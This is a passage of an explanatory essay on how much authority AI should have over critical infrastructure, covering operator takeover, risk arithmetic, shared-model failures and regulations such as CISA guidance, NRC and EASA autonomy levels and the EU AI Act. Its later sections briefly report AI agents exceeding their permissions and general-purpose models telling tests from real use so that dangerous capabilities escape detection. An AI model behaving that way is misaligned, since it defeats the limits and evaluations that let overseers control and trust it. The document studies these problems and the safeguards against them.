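This is the strongest evidence here for any remedy, because it tested how people responded to an unexpected failure. The display let them check the advice against the traffic instead of relying on the software's account of its reasoning. The same approach could work with a neural network that nobody can interpret. At the tank plant, a graph of the level, inflow and outflow would help an operator spot a bad pump speed even if the AI couldn't explain it. But the graph would need its own sensors, and the operator would need time to read it.

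Practice could preserve skills that a display can't. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time in a simulator. Ten minutes in each of 200 shifts would add up to about 33 hours a year. The plant would run a little less efficiently during those minutes, and the interlocks would still have to guard against mistakes. Bainbridge didn't test how much practice would be enough.

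Practicing on a plant that is running normally also doesn't prepare operators for every emergency. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations instead of set responses to particular faults. She warned against making the real automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

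Adaptive allocation would move tasks between people and machines as conditions change. The tank's AI might give the operator control during quiet periods and take it back when several alarms sound at once. This could give the operator practice without adding work when they are busiest. None of these experiments tested it, though, and a poorly timed handover could give an operator control when they are least able to use it. The operator also has to know at every moment whether the AI or a person is controlling the pump.

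### When "a human can always take over" is a safeguard

An operator who is allowed to take over with a manual switch may not be able to do so in time. If a pressure vessel will rupture in 30 seconds and its operators need 35 seconds to respond, they are no use as a backup, however skilled they are. Bainbridge argued that failures lasting only a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process "should not be built".

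When operators have minutes to respond, as at the tank, a takeover can reduce the risk, but the owner should measure how often it succeeds. Trainers could test operators who have supervised the AI for months by stopping or misleading it in a simulator without warning them. An announced drill would be too easy, because the operators wouldn't have to notice the failure themselves. The test should include night-shift staff and people who joined after the AI was introduced, since the most experienced operator may not be on duty when it fails.

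Suppose eight out of ten operators in a test stop the tank from overflowing. Even if the true success rate were only 50 per cent, a group of ten would do at least this well about 5 per cent of the time. The company would therefore need more tests before relying on an 80 per cent success rate, and would need to repeat them as operators' skills changed. It would also need to know whether the fault that disabled the AI could disable the operator's displays or the manual controls.

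When a failure develops over days or weeks, people have time to call in specialists, inspect the equipment and correct their own mistakes. Human takeover can then be a strong safeguard if the company still employs people who know how to run the process. A company that uses automation to cut staff may keep working manual controls but have nobody who can use them well.

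## Does more authority mean more catastrophic exposure?

The case for worrying most about AI that controls equipment directly has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI's wrong output can cause a catastrophe only if it reaches dangerous equipment.
2. Direct control removes the human check on each action.
3. When an action takes effect quickly, people can't correct it in time.
4. Some effects, such as deaths, are permanent.
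5. Catastrophic exposure therefore rises with an AI's authority, most steeply where its actions are fast and irreversible, even if few organisations use such systems.

The conclusion holds if nothing else changes. Suppose the tank plant's AI recommends pump speeds, and the owner connects it directly to the pump. The wrong speeds the operator would have accepted still reach the pump, and now the ones the operator would have rejected do too. The chance that nothing stops a wrong output therefore stays the same or rises.

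Owners rarely change only the AI's authority, though. They may also add limits, cut staff or choose a different process for the AI to run. A system with more authority can therefore have less exposure than one that only gives advice.

### Multiplying the risk

A simple product shows how this can happen:

*expected yearly loss = wrong outputs per year × share not intercepted × share not undone in time × loss from each*

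Unlike exposure, this product counts how often the AI goes wrong.

Suppose an AI at a petrol tank produces 100 seriously wrong pump speeds a year, and a spill and fire would cost $10 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| What the AI may do | Not intercepted | Not undone in time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend any speed to an operator with time to check | 10% | 1% | $1 million |
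| Recommend any speed to a rushed operator | 60% | 1% | $6 million |
| Set any speed itself | 100% | 1% | $10 million |
| Set speeds itself, but only between 40 and 80 per cent | 70% | 0.1% | $0.7 million |

In the last row, the motor drive rejects 30 of the 100 wrong speeds as out of range. The other 70 reach the pump, but the tank fills more slowly than it would at full speed, so people have longer to step in. This AI has more authority than the unlimited adviser, yet its expected loss is lower, even when the adviser's operator has time to check.

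The operator's check is still valuable. If the motor drive kept the same limits but the AI only recommended speeds, and an unhurried operator caught nine in ten of the remaining errors, the expected loss would fall to $70,000. In this example the check cuts the loss by a factor of 10 and the limits by a factor of about 14, so having both is safest.

The factors also affect each other. An operator is often rushed because the tank is filling quickly, which also leaves less time to undo a mistake. The table keeps the second share at 1 per cent for the rushed operator, so it probably makes haste look less dangerous than it is.

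### What an average hides

Two plants can have the same expected loss and very different worst cases. Suppose one plant has ten spills a year that cost $100,000 each. Another has no spills, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that would cost $10 billion and kill thousands of people. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year.

Over 30 years, the second plant has a 99.7 per cent chance of having no accidents, so a manager who compared the two plants' records would almost certainly call it the safer one. Its owner also has a financial reason to tolerate the risk. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss from the explosion is only $100,000 a year, and its neighbours and the state bear the rest.

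The share of errors that operators catch can mislead in the same way. An operator who catches 90 of 100 wrong recommendations may miss the ten that look most plausible. If one of those ten could cause an explosion, the 90 per cent catch rate gives no protection against it. To find the worst case, engineers have to work backwards from the explosion to the outputs that could cause it, then ask what would stop each one.

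### How much a human check is worth

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action is a good way to control AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that this usually cancels much of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a competitor with a less safe system. They prefer methods between full delegation and constant approval, such as audits, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold.

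Time pressure can give advice more influence. Pathologists gave an AI's estimates more weight when a countdown was running, and airline pilots have almost no time to question TCAS, the collision avoidance system. The AI at ENEOS Materials moves valves directly, but within independent limits. Direct control without such limits can be disastrous, as it was with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Limits have a weakness too, because engineers set them for situations they can foresee. A command to run a pump at 60 per cent speed is within the permitted range but still wrong if a pipe downstream has burst. The motor drive will accept that command, whereas an operator who hears about the leak by telephone can stop the pump.

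Sharma and Pursiainen similarly argue that in a crisis unlike its training data, an AI may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine or repeat an earlier response. They would let machines handle the millisecond balancing of a power grid within preset limits, but require a person's approval to restore service after an outage, where a mistake could do great harm. They also warn that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis. How well supervisors cope when automation fails is still disputed, so an owner shouldn't assume that a person will save the plant in every situation the engineers didn't anticipate.

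### When advice alone can be catastrophic

An AI's output can also affect dangerous equipment through a person. Zheng and colleagues note that an AI that only gives advice can still "indirectly degrade human decisions". For most advisory systems, the recipient's own power to act limits the damage. The most extreme exception is a warning of nuclear attack, whose recipient may command an arsenal and have only minutes to decide.

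On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five missiles were on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. The warning system couldn't launch anything, so it had the lowest degree of authority. But a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so Soviet leaders would have had less time than that to decide how to respond.

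Four years earlier, screens at the US air defence command had shown a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. That check worked because the sensors didn't depend on the faulty display. If an AI combined all the sensor data into one assessment, and officers couldn't see the original readings in time, the same mistake would be much harder to catch.

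Even a small chance of acting on a false warning adds up over decades. If a false warning occurred every ten years, and leaders acted on one in a hundred, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years would be about 5 per cent. These rates are invented, but no realistic improvement in plant safety could offset a risk of that size.

The premise that a wrong output must reach equipment is therefore true only if "reach" includes persuading someone. How dangerous advice is depends on what the recipient can do with it and whether they have the time and independent evidence to doubt it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their general optimism about human control doesn't cover this case.

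### Fast action can also prevent harm

The premise about speed is the best supported of the four, and Knight Capital's losses are an example. But a relief valve or an operating limit may act fast enough even when people are too slow to intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to keep handling very fast tasks this way. In their example, reactor control, "tightly scoped" automatic tools do the high-speed work and people keep control of the overall system. This describes a protective relay well, since a relay can disconnect only its own power line, but it would not describe a learned controller that could move every valve in a plant within a second, even if a person chose its goals.

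Withholding authority can also lead to deaths. A ground-collision system that only gave advice couldn't save an unconscious F-16 pilot. Measuring only exposure leaves out the accidents that an AI would prevent.

Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every 100 years, and the vessel ruptures before operators can respond. An AI that can open a vent prevents 99 of every 100 ruptures, but once every 1,000 years it opens the vent for no reason and releases toxic gas. Without the AI, the plant has 100 ruptures in 10,000 years. With it, the plant has one rupture and ten accidental releases. The plant's exposure to AI error has gone from zero to something serious, but it has 89 per cent fewer accidents. (A simple relief valve that vented into a closed tank might do better than either.)

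Some of an AI's effects are permanent, but permanence has no fixed connection with how much authority the AI has. Zheng and colleagues write that reversibility decreases as an AI gains autonomy, which may describe how companies tend to assign permissions but isn't a general rule. For example, an AI may adjust an office building's cooling without approval, yet almost everything it does is easy to reverse. An AI that only advises engineers on the size of oilfield equipment can lead to a permanent mistake at the bottom of a well.

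Designers can often make actions more reversible without changing who approves them. At a chemical plant, an AI's vent command could send gas to a holding vessel, so that the AI could relieve the pressure without being able to poison the neighbours. Operators could later return the gas to the process or release it deliberately.

### Authority that grows without a decision

An AI's authority can also grow after installation without anyone formally increasing it. Suppose the tank's AI recommends pump speeds, and 99 in 100 are good. The night shift starts pressing "accept" without looking. Recommendations still pile up when the operator is away from the desk, so a supervisor asks IT to have the software accept them automatically after ten minutes. A year later the AI runs the pump for most of the night, but the plant's safety documents still describe it as an adviser.

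Limits can loosen in the same way. During a busy week, an engineer raises the maximum speed from 80 per cent to 90 and forgets to lower it again. The next engineer assumes that 90 was always the limit and raises it to 95. Each increase looks small compared with the previous limit, but nobody has checked whether operators could still stop an overflow at the new speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the added risks to discourage companies from giving up too much control. This is plausible for frequent, visible errors, since a company would soon disconnect an AI that ran its pump dry every week. It is much less plausible for the plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding each year, because every uneventful year makes the AI look more trustworthy and gives managers another reason to extend its authority.

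In 2026 developers also reported AI agents that went beyond what they had been permitted to do (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). Permission and authority can therefore differ. An agent that holds a password for the motor drive has authority over the pump even if its instructions forbid it to touch the pump. A limit in the motor drive would still hold if the agent disregarded those instructions.

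### One model in a hundred plants

A single plant's exposure doesn't show what would happen if many plants used the same AI. Suppose 100 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, one occurs about every ten years, and two or more occur in the same year about once every 215 years. If instead a shared flaw makes the AI fail everywhere at once, failure occurs only once every 1,000 years but hits all 100 plants. Both cases average one plant failure every ten years.

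Simultaneous failures can be far worse than the same number of separate ones. A grid that keeps 3,000 megawatts of generation in reserve can lose a 500-megawatt power station without cutting off customers. If ten such stations stop together, the grid is short by 2,000 megawatts and may black out.

Conventional software has already failed on this scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

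AI adds another common cause, because every copy of a model has the same gaps in what it learned. If the training data contained no severe heatwaves, every copy might misjudge the same hot afternoon. Installing updates at a few plants first would expose a flaw that shows up within days, but not one that appears only during a heatwave. Using different models would help, unless their developers trained them on the same incomplete data.

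Advisory AI systems can also fail together, by sending the same bad recommendation to a hundred control rooms. Interlocks at each site would limit the damage there, but customers would still lose electricity if a hundred power stations all shut down safely in the same minute.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider a consumer version of this danger, in which one AI agent controls almost every device and causes catastrophic loss of data. They regard that concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident, and favour decentralisation. In industry, having many owners wouldn't guarantee a variety of systems, because competing companies could buy controllers from competing suppliers and still depend on one underlying model.

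### Will dangerous uses spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting organisations to use them. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect safety concerns to keep that work slow.

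Their 2025 essay draws on about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A newer product from the health software company Epic predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe.

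Controlling machinery differs from making decisions about patients and defendants, but industry has often been just as cautious. ENEOS Materials, for example, increased its AI's authority only in steps. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that an AI will have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions.

Slow adoption reduces the total risk. If ten plants use the AI and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion every year, the chance of at least one explosion is about 1 in 1,000 a year. With 1,000 plants, it is almost 1 in 10. But the worst explosion at any one plant is just as bad whether ten plants use the AI or 1,000, and the people who live beside that plant are in just as much danger.

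Trying out an AI in roles with less authority may also become less informative. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This problem is serious for an agent built on a language model but smaller for a narrow controller that receives only temperatures and flow rates, although such a controller can still encounter conditions that its tests left out.

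Attackers can also cause harm without waiting for industry's slow adoption of AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Intruders could use AI against the controls of a water company that has never bought an AI system.

The strongest reply to their prediction is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. It argues that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, will set the pace of adoption. An untested update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made it call itself "MechaHitler" for hours, yet millions of people kept using it for factual questions afterwards. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by their hospitals.

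The doctors are the more worrying example for critical systems. A control room operator could likewise ask a chatbot on a phone about an unfamiliar alarm, and the AI would be informing the operator without the plant owner's approval. But the chatbot would have no connection to the equipment. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where companies need robots or have to refit factories, but expects AI to help overcome them. It is more concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces, and points to $800 million of US defence contracts with four AI developers.

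Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a later guide in AI as Normal Technology that people don't necessarily rely on a product just because it is available. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. Even in high-risk professions, they argue, most tasks are mundane. A survey of US doctors found widespread use of AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 per cent reported using a chatbot to help with diagnosis. Malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation also discourage doctors from handing over their judgement to AI.

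The gap between 12 and 76 per cent shows how much the answer depends on what a survey counts as clinical use. For power stations and chemical plants, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case, because connecting an AI to the controls takes engineering work and usually approval. They leave out military AI, so they have no comparable answer about armed forces.

They also argue that many limits on AI lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That argument is strong for a steel relief valve but weaker for a company rule, which managers under commercial pressure can relax.

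By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had changed part of their position. They wrote that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing AI. They still argued that rogue behaviour had been discovered while agents were far from causing serious harm, which gives society time to react.

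Early warnings of that kind are less dependable in critical systems, where the first visible failure may already be a disaster. With MCAS, the warning was a fatal crash, and it didn't prevent a second one.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement by the two camps, opposes letting AI control critical systems autonomously. Taken literally, that would rule out the controller at ENEOS Materials, which has a good record and several independent protections. The rule makes more sense for AI whose mistakes no other safeguard could stop.

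### Eleven cases compared

Most of the systems below are conventional software, but engineers could ask the same questions about a learned system. MCAS and the F-16's ground-collision system had the same degree of authority and acted equally fast; they differ mainly in the last two columns. The nuclear warning has less authority than either but could lead to the worst outcome.

| Case | Authority | Time to respond | Can people undo the effects? | Limits and independent checks |
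|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search at Diablo Canyon | Informing | Usually ample | Yes, if staff spot the error before acting on it | No connection to the reactor; original documents unchanged |
| FirstEnergy's alarms, 2003 | Informing | More than an hour | Power returned, but not everything lost in the blackout | Phone calls and other displays, which operators didn't use effectively |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Informing | Minutes | No, once missiles launch | The duty officer's judgement |
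| GridOptions in the Netherlands | Recommending | An evening | Usually, by switching the lines back | A separate simulator check; operators do the switching |
| TCAS on airliners | Recommending, but binding in practice | Seconds | Only before a collision | Pilots may refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft |
| Google's data-centre cooling | Acting | Minutes | Mostly | Two layers of limits, a fallback and a human override |
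| Distillation tower at ENEOS Materials | Acting | Probably minutes | Usually, by resetting the valves | Rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks and an off switch |
| Protective relay in New Mexico | Acting | Milliseconds | Usually, by reconnecting the line | Controls only its own breaker, under a fixed rule |
| Knight Capital's order router | Acting | Fractions of a second per trade | Not without heavy losses | A $2 million limit that couldn't stop trading |
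| MCAS before the redesign | Acting | Seconds | Only while pilots could still recover | One sensor, repeated commands and no cap on the total |
| Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 | Acting | Seconds | Usually, since the aircraft climbs to safety | Acts only near the ground; pilots can interrupt it |

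## How regulators and operators limit AI authority

Rules for AI in critical systems could limit how much authority it has, how fast its actions take effect, or how much harm they could do. They could also require that people be able to reverse those actions. Most existing rules limit authority or harm. Few deal directly with speed, and hardly any with reversibility. Many are voluntary or still in draft.

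### Guidance for operational technology

CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on 3 December 2025 for owners of every kind of critical infrastructure. It advises them to "limit active control" of equipment by AI when no human is in the loop, for safety and because an AI may respond too slowly for some processes.

The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, described this advice more narrowly, telling owners to put a human in the loop for "critical decisions" (NSA, 2025). A controller that makes a small adjustment every five minutes might never make a decision anyone would call critical, so under the NSA's wording it could run without approval.

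CISA is strictest about language models, which it almost entirely rules out for safety decisions. If another kind of AI directly changes how equipment is controlled, CISA suggests adding points at which a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger this step. At the tank plant, the AI might run the pump by itself while the level is between 7 and 8.5 metres, but need the operator's approval outside that range.

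The agencies also want every AI-run process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens. The fallback can cut a fault short, but it can't reverse what the AI has already done. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators know about them, but doesn't say at what speed a process becomes too fast for humans to supervise.

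Owners can also give an AI authority without meaning to, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in. CISA recommends contracts that make vendors disclose these features and let operators disable them. It also recommends logging an AI's actions under a separate identity, so investigators can tell its commands from a person's.

None of this is compulsory. The document states that it imposes no requirements and that anyone who follows it does so voluntarily.

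### Nuclear and aviation levels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* has five "notional" levels of AI and autonomy for nuclear plants. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has four for aviation (EASA, 2026). The two scales assign different numbers to the same degree of authority.

| Degree of authority | NRC level | EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| None, or background analysis | 0: no AI | 0: AI gathers and analyses data, with no link to decisions |
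| Informing | 1: AI assists people without affecting plant safety or control | 1: AI supports people's analysis or decisions |
| Recommending | 2: a person vets and carries out advice that could affect safety | 1: as above |
| Acting under supervision | 3: AI decides and operates with human oversight | 2: AI makes automatic decisions or takes actions under human oversight |
| Acting with little or no supervision | 4: AI operates without relying on people | 3: people have a limited role or none during operation |

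A "level 2" AI only recommends actions in a nuclear plant but can take them in an aircraft. The NRC's levels also depend on both the AI's authority and the harm it could cause, which leaves a gap. An AI that directly controls the heating in a plant's office building has more authority than a level 1 AI, which only assists people, but it can't affect reactor safety as a level 3 AI can.

The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system, such as a reactor protection system that activates when a reading crosses a limit, follows rules that people wrote in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. A learned replacement for the tank's float switch could therefore face closer scrutiny than the switch, even though both can do the same thing to the pump.

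These levels don't yet determine what a nuclear plant may install. The NRC said that higher levels might need greater scrutiny, but its plan is part of a report series that can't create legal requirements. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC data scientist Matt Dennis says a review found the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough" to adapt to AI. An NRC project plan still includes a task to develop a regulatory framework for autonomous nuclear operations.

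Some existing guidance assumes that people are in the control room. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of guides on keeping its air breathable and its radiation low during an accident. If an AI ran the plant alone, regulators might rewrite them to protect the equipment instead. In November 2026 the agency's web page on AI, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), listed a public workshop held that September but no rule on AI autonomy. (The title is the US government's new official term for AI.)

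Europe's aviation rules are further along but also unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal, covering AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance that extends to level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

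### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties depend mainly on what an AI is used for. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the Act classifies an AI as "high-risk" if it serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property.

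Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, but the Act doesn't ban fully automatic operation. Where appropriate, the AI must have built-in limits that it can't override. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the article mentions automation bias. They must also be able to interrupt the AI with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This requirement is hard to meet when the AI runs a process with no easy safe state, such as a power grid.

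These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission had said most high-risk rules would start applying on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The December 2027 date applies to safety components in critical infrastructure.

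The EU AI Act classifies AI partly by sector, which produces some odd results. An AI safety component at a drinking-water tank is high-risk, but the same AI at a petrol tank beside a housing estate is not, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include petrol storage. Other safety laws still apply to the petrol site. The Act covers aircraft separately by amending the EU's main aviation law, and EASA drafted its 2025 proposal in response.

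### Functional-safety standards

Long before regulators wrote rules for AI, engineers used a method called functional safety to limit what conventional controllers could do. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard, they estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise and how often the resulting accident would be tolerable. The gap determines how reliable the protection must be, on a scale of "safety integrity levels" (SILs) from 1 to 4.

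Suppose the owner of a petrol tank can tolerate one spill in 5,000 years. Under IEC 61511, the safety standard for process industries, engineers must assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The backup float switch can then fail no more than about once in every 440 times it is needed, which requires SIL 2 (failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000). If an AI controller let the level rise too high once a year, the switch could fail no more than once in 5,000 times, which requires SIL 3.

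An AI can therefore run the pump without being fully trusted, if the switch is good enough. A record without failures also counts for little. After four years without a failure, the controller at ENEOS Materials would still count as failing about once in 11 years, unless its developers had built it to the safety standard.

The standards also require protection to finish its work within the "process safety time", the period between a fault and the accident it would cause. This is much the same as a time budget. In the pressure-vessel example, the relief valve would open in time, but the operator would be too slow.

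Using AI for the protection itself is much harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 or above. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two documents from 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance, but sets no requirements, on using AI in safety functions and on conventional protection around equipment that an AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe an AI and take control from it in time. In December 2025, CISA still listed a lack of suitable standards among the obstacles, because most technical standards for AI were written for office computing.

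### Military rules and the US-China understanding

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems don't select people as targets.

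The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to stop or request further instructions if it can't complete an attack within the period and area its commander intended. In July 2026, an AI policy from the US Department of Transportation (DOT 2026) cited the directive as existing policy for national security uses.

The United States and China have a much vaguer understanding. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The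 AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell what "involved" means. It could mean that a person must approve each attack, or only that a person must supervise a system that attacks by itself. Either reading would allow an AI to warn leaders of a missile attack and leave them a few minutes to decide. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, a human was fully involved, but the danger came from the warning.

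### What each set of rules limits

| Rules | Main limit | Speed | Reversibility | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Direct control without a human in the loop | Warns that faults may outpace operators | Requires a fallback, which can't undo harm | Voluntary |
| NRC's levels | Authority and effect on plant safety | Not in the levels | Not in the levels | Notional |
| EASA's levels | Authority | Not in the levels | Not in the levels | Guidance, with rules proposed |
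| EU AI Act | Safety components in listed sectors | People must be able to interrupt the AI | Stopping must lead to a safe state | Law, with these duties due in December 2027 |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Frequency and severity of accidents | Protection must act before the accident | Considered only as part of severity | In use, and compulsory where a law or contract requires them |
| Directive 3000.09 | Authority to use force | Exempts some fast defensive systems | Not a separate test | In force for the US military |

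Companies can fill some of these gaps with their own rules, which they can also relax without outside approval. ExxonMobil's framework, for instance, makes reversibility part of each decision about an AI's permissions.

### One tank controller under two sets of rules

Suppose the learned tank controller that Bye discusses sets the speed of a nuclear plant's cooling-water pump while operators watch. If the AI lets the tank run low, an independent switch starts a backup pump.

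Under the NRC's scheme, this AI is at level 3 because it carries out operations that could affect safety and people supervise it. It would drop to level 2 if the owner made operators approve each pump speed, but would stay at level 3 if the owner removed the low-level switch.

Functional safety leads to nearly the opposite judgement. Removing the switch takes away the protection the whole design depends on. Adding an operator's approval helps much less, since engineers commonly assume a person will fail to respond correctly at least one time in ten. Bye reasons similarly about the nuclear tank, where the safety claim can rest on the conventional backup systems instead of the AI.

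The two approaches can diverge widely, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the AI in each of two plants makes one dangerous error a year. In the first plant, the AI only recommends speeds, operators catch nine errors in ten, and there is no switch, so the plant loses its cooling water about once every ten years. In the second, the AI acts by itself and the switch fails once in 1,000 times, so the loss happens about once every 1,000 years. The second plant loses its cooling water 100 times less often, but its AI has the higher autonomy level and might attract more scrutiny.

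The NRC said it would consider "multiple criteria", not just the level of autonomy, in deciding how closely to regulate an AI system. A plant also couldn't simply remove an important safety device. GlobalSpec's *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* describes guidance that considers both an AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. That is a better basis for regulation because it would distinguish an AI controlling a cooling-water tank from one controlling a tank that supplies the staff showers.

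Bye suggests that a fully autonomous reactor might be acceptable in a satellite or on the Moon, where a failure would threaten few people, but he expects ordinary plants to still need human oversight.

### Oversight on paper

A company can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by appointing someone who lacks the time or independent information to check the AI's advice. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Experiments on hurried experts, and the dispute over how well supervisors take over from automation, give regulators good reason not to accept the phrase "human in the loop" on its own.

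EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes a test for software that aviation companies use in safety work. If someone fully and independently verifies the software's output, the software may not need formal approval. If people rely on the output without such a check, for example by pressing "accept" without reading it, the software should meet a standard that matches the risk.

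Data protection regulators have been more specific, though their rules concern decisions about individuals and don't apply to equipment such as pumps. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the Dutch authority expects reviewers to have enough time, a manageable workload and real power to override the software. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), similarly says that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how it is designed and how it works in practice. A plant inspector could adopt the Dutch criteria almost unchanged, by timing operators in a simulator and comparing the result with the time available before harm occurs.

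### Could strict rules keep out safer automation?

Rules that always require human approval would exclude protective relays and the F-16's ground-collision system, which work because they act without waiting for it. A rule that discouraged all AI control could prevent a learned controller from replacing tired operators who make more mistakes than it does.

Most of these rules leave room for such systems. CISA uses the word "limit" rather than "ban", the AI Act permits full automation, and Directive 3000.09 exempts fast defence. EASA acknowledges that some AI can make flying safer in ways that conventional methods can't, but insists that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations.

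The cost of proving that an AI is safe could still keep out a good system. CISA's advice to consider established technology before AI is sensible, because a relief valve or a fixed rule often provides a fast response without the uncertainty of a learned model. The objection about cost is strongest where no conventional device can do the job. In those cases, a regulator should compare the accidents the AI might cause with those that would happen without it.

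### New York's audit of its utilities

There is little public evidence on whether companies follow limits on AI authority. CISA's guidance is voluntary, and the AI Act's duties for critical infrastructure don't apply yet. New York's Public Service Commission has opened an inquiry into utilities but is still finding out which AI systems they have.

The commission's order gave the companies until 16 November 2026 to submit their inventories. Utility Dive reports that they must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, said it used AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting possible equipment problems. The companies will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

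The order defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This covers all three degrees of authority, so a list of uses alone wouldn't show which programs can operate equipment. A model that forecasts outages and a controller that opens a gas valve could each appear as one line on the list. To compare them, the commission would need to know what commands each AI can send, what external limits apply to it and how quickly a wrong command could do harm.

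Written policies also don't show what operators do in practice. CISA recommends recording an AI's inputs and outputs, and a utility could record operators' responses as well. If operators approved most recommendations within two seconds, the commission would have evidence that the company's "human in the loop" wasn't checking them.
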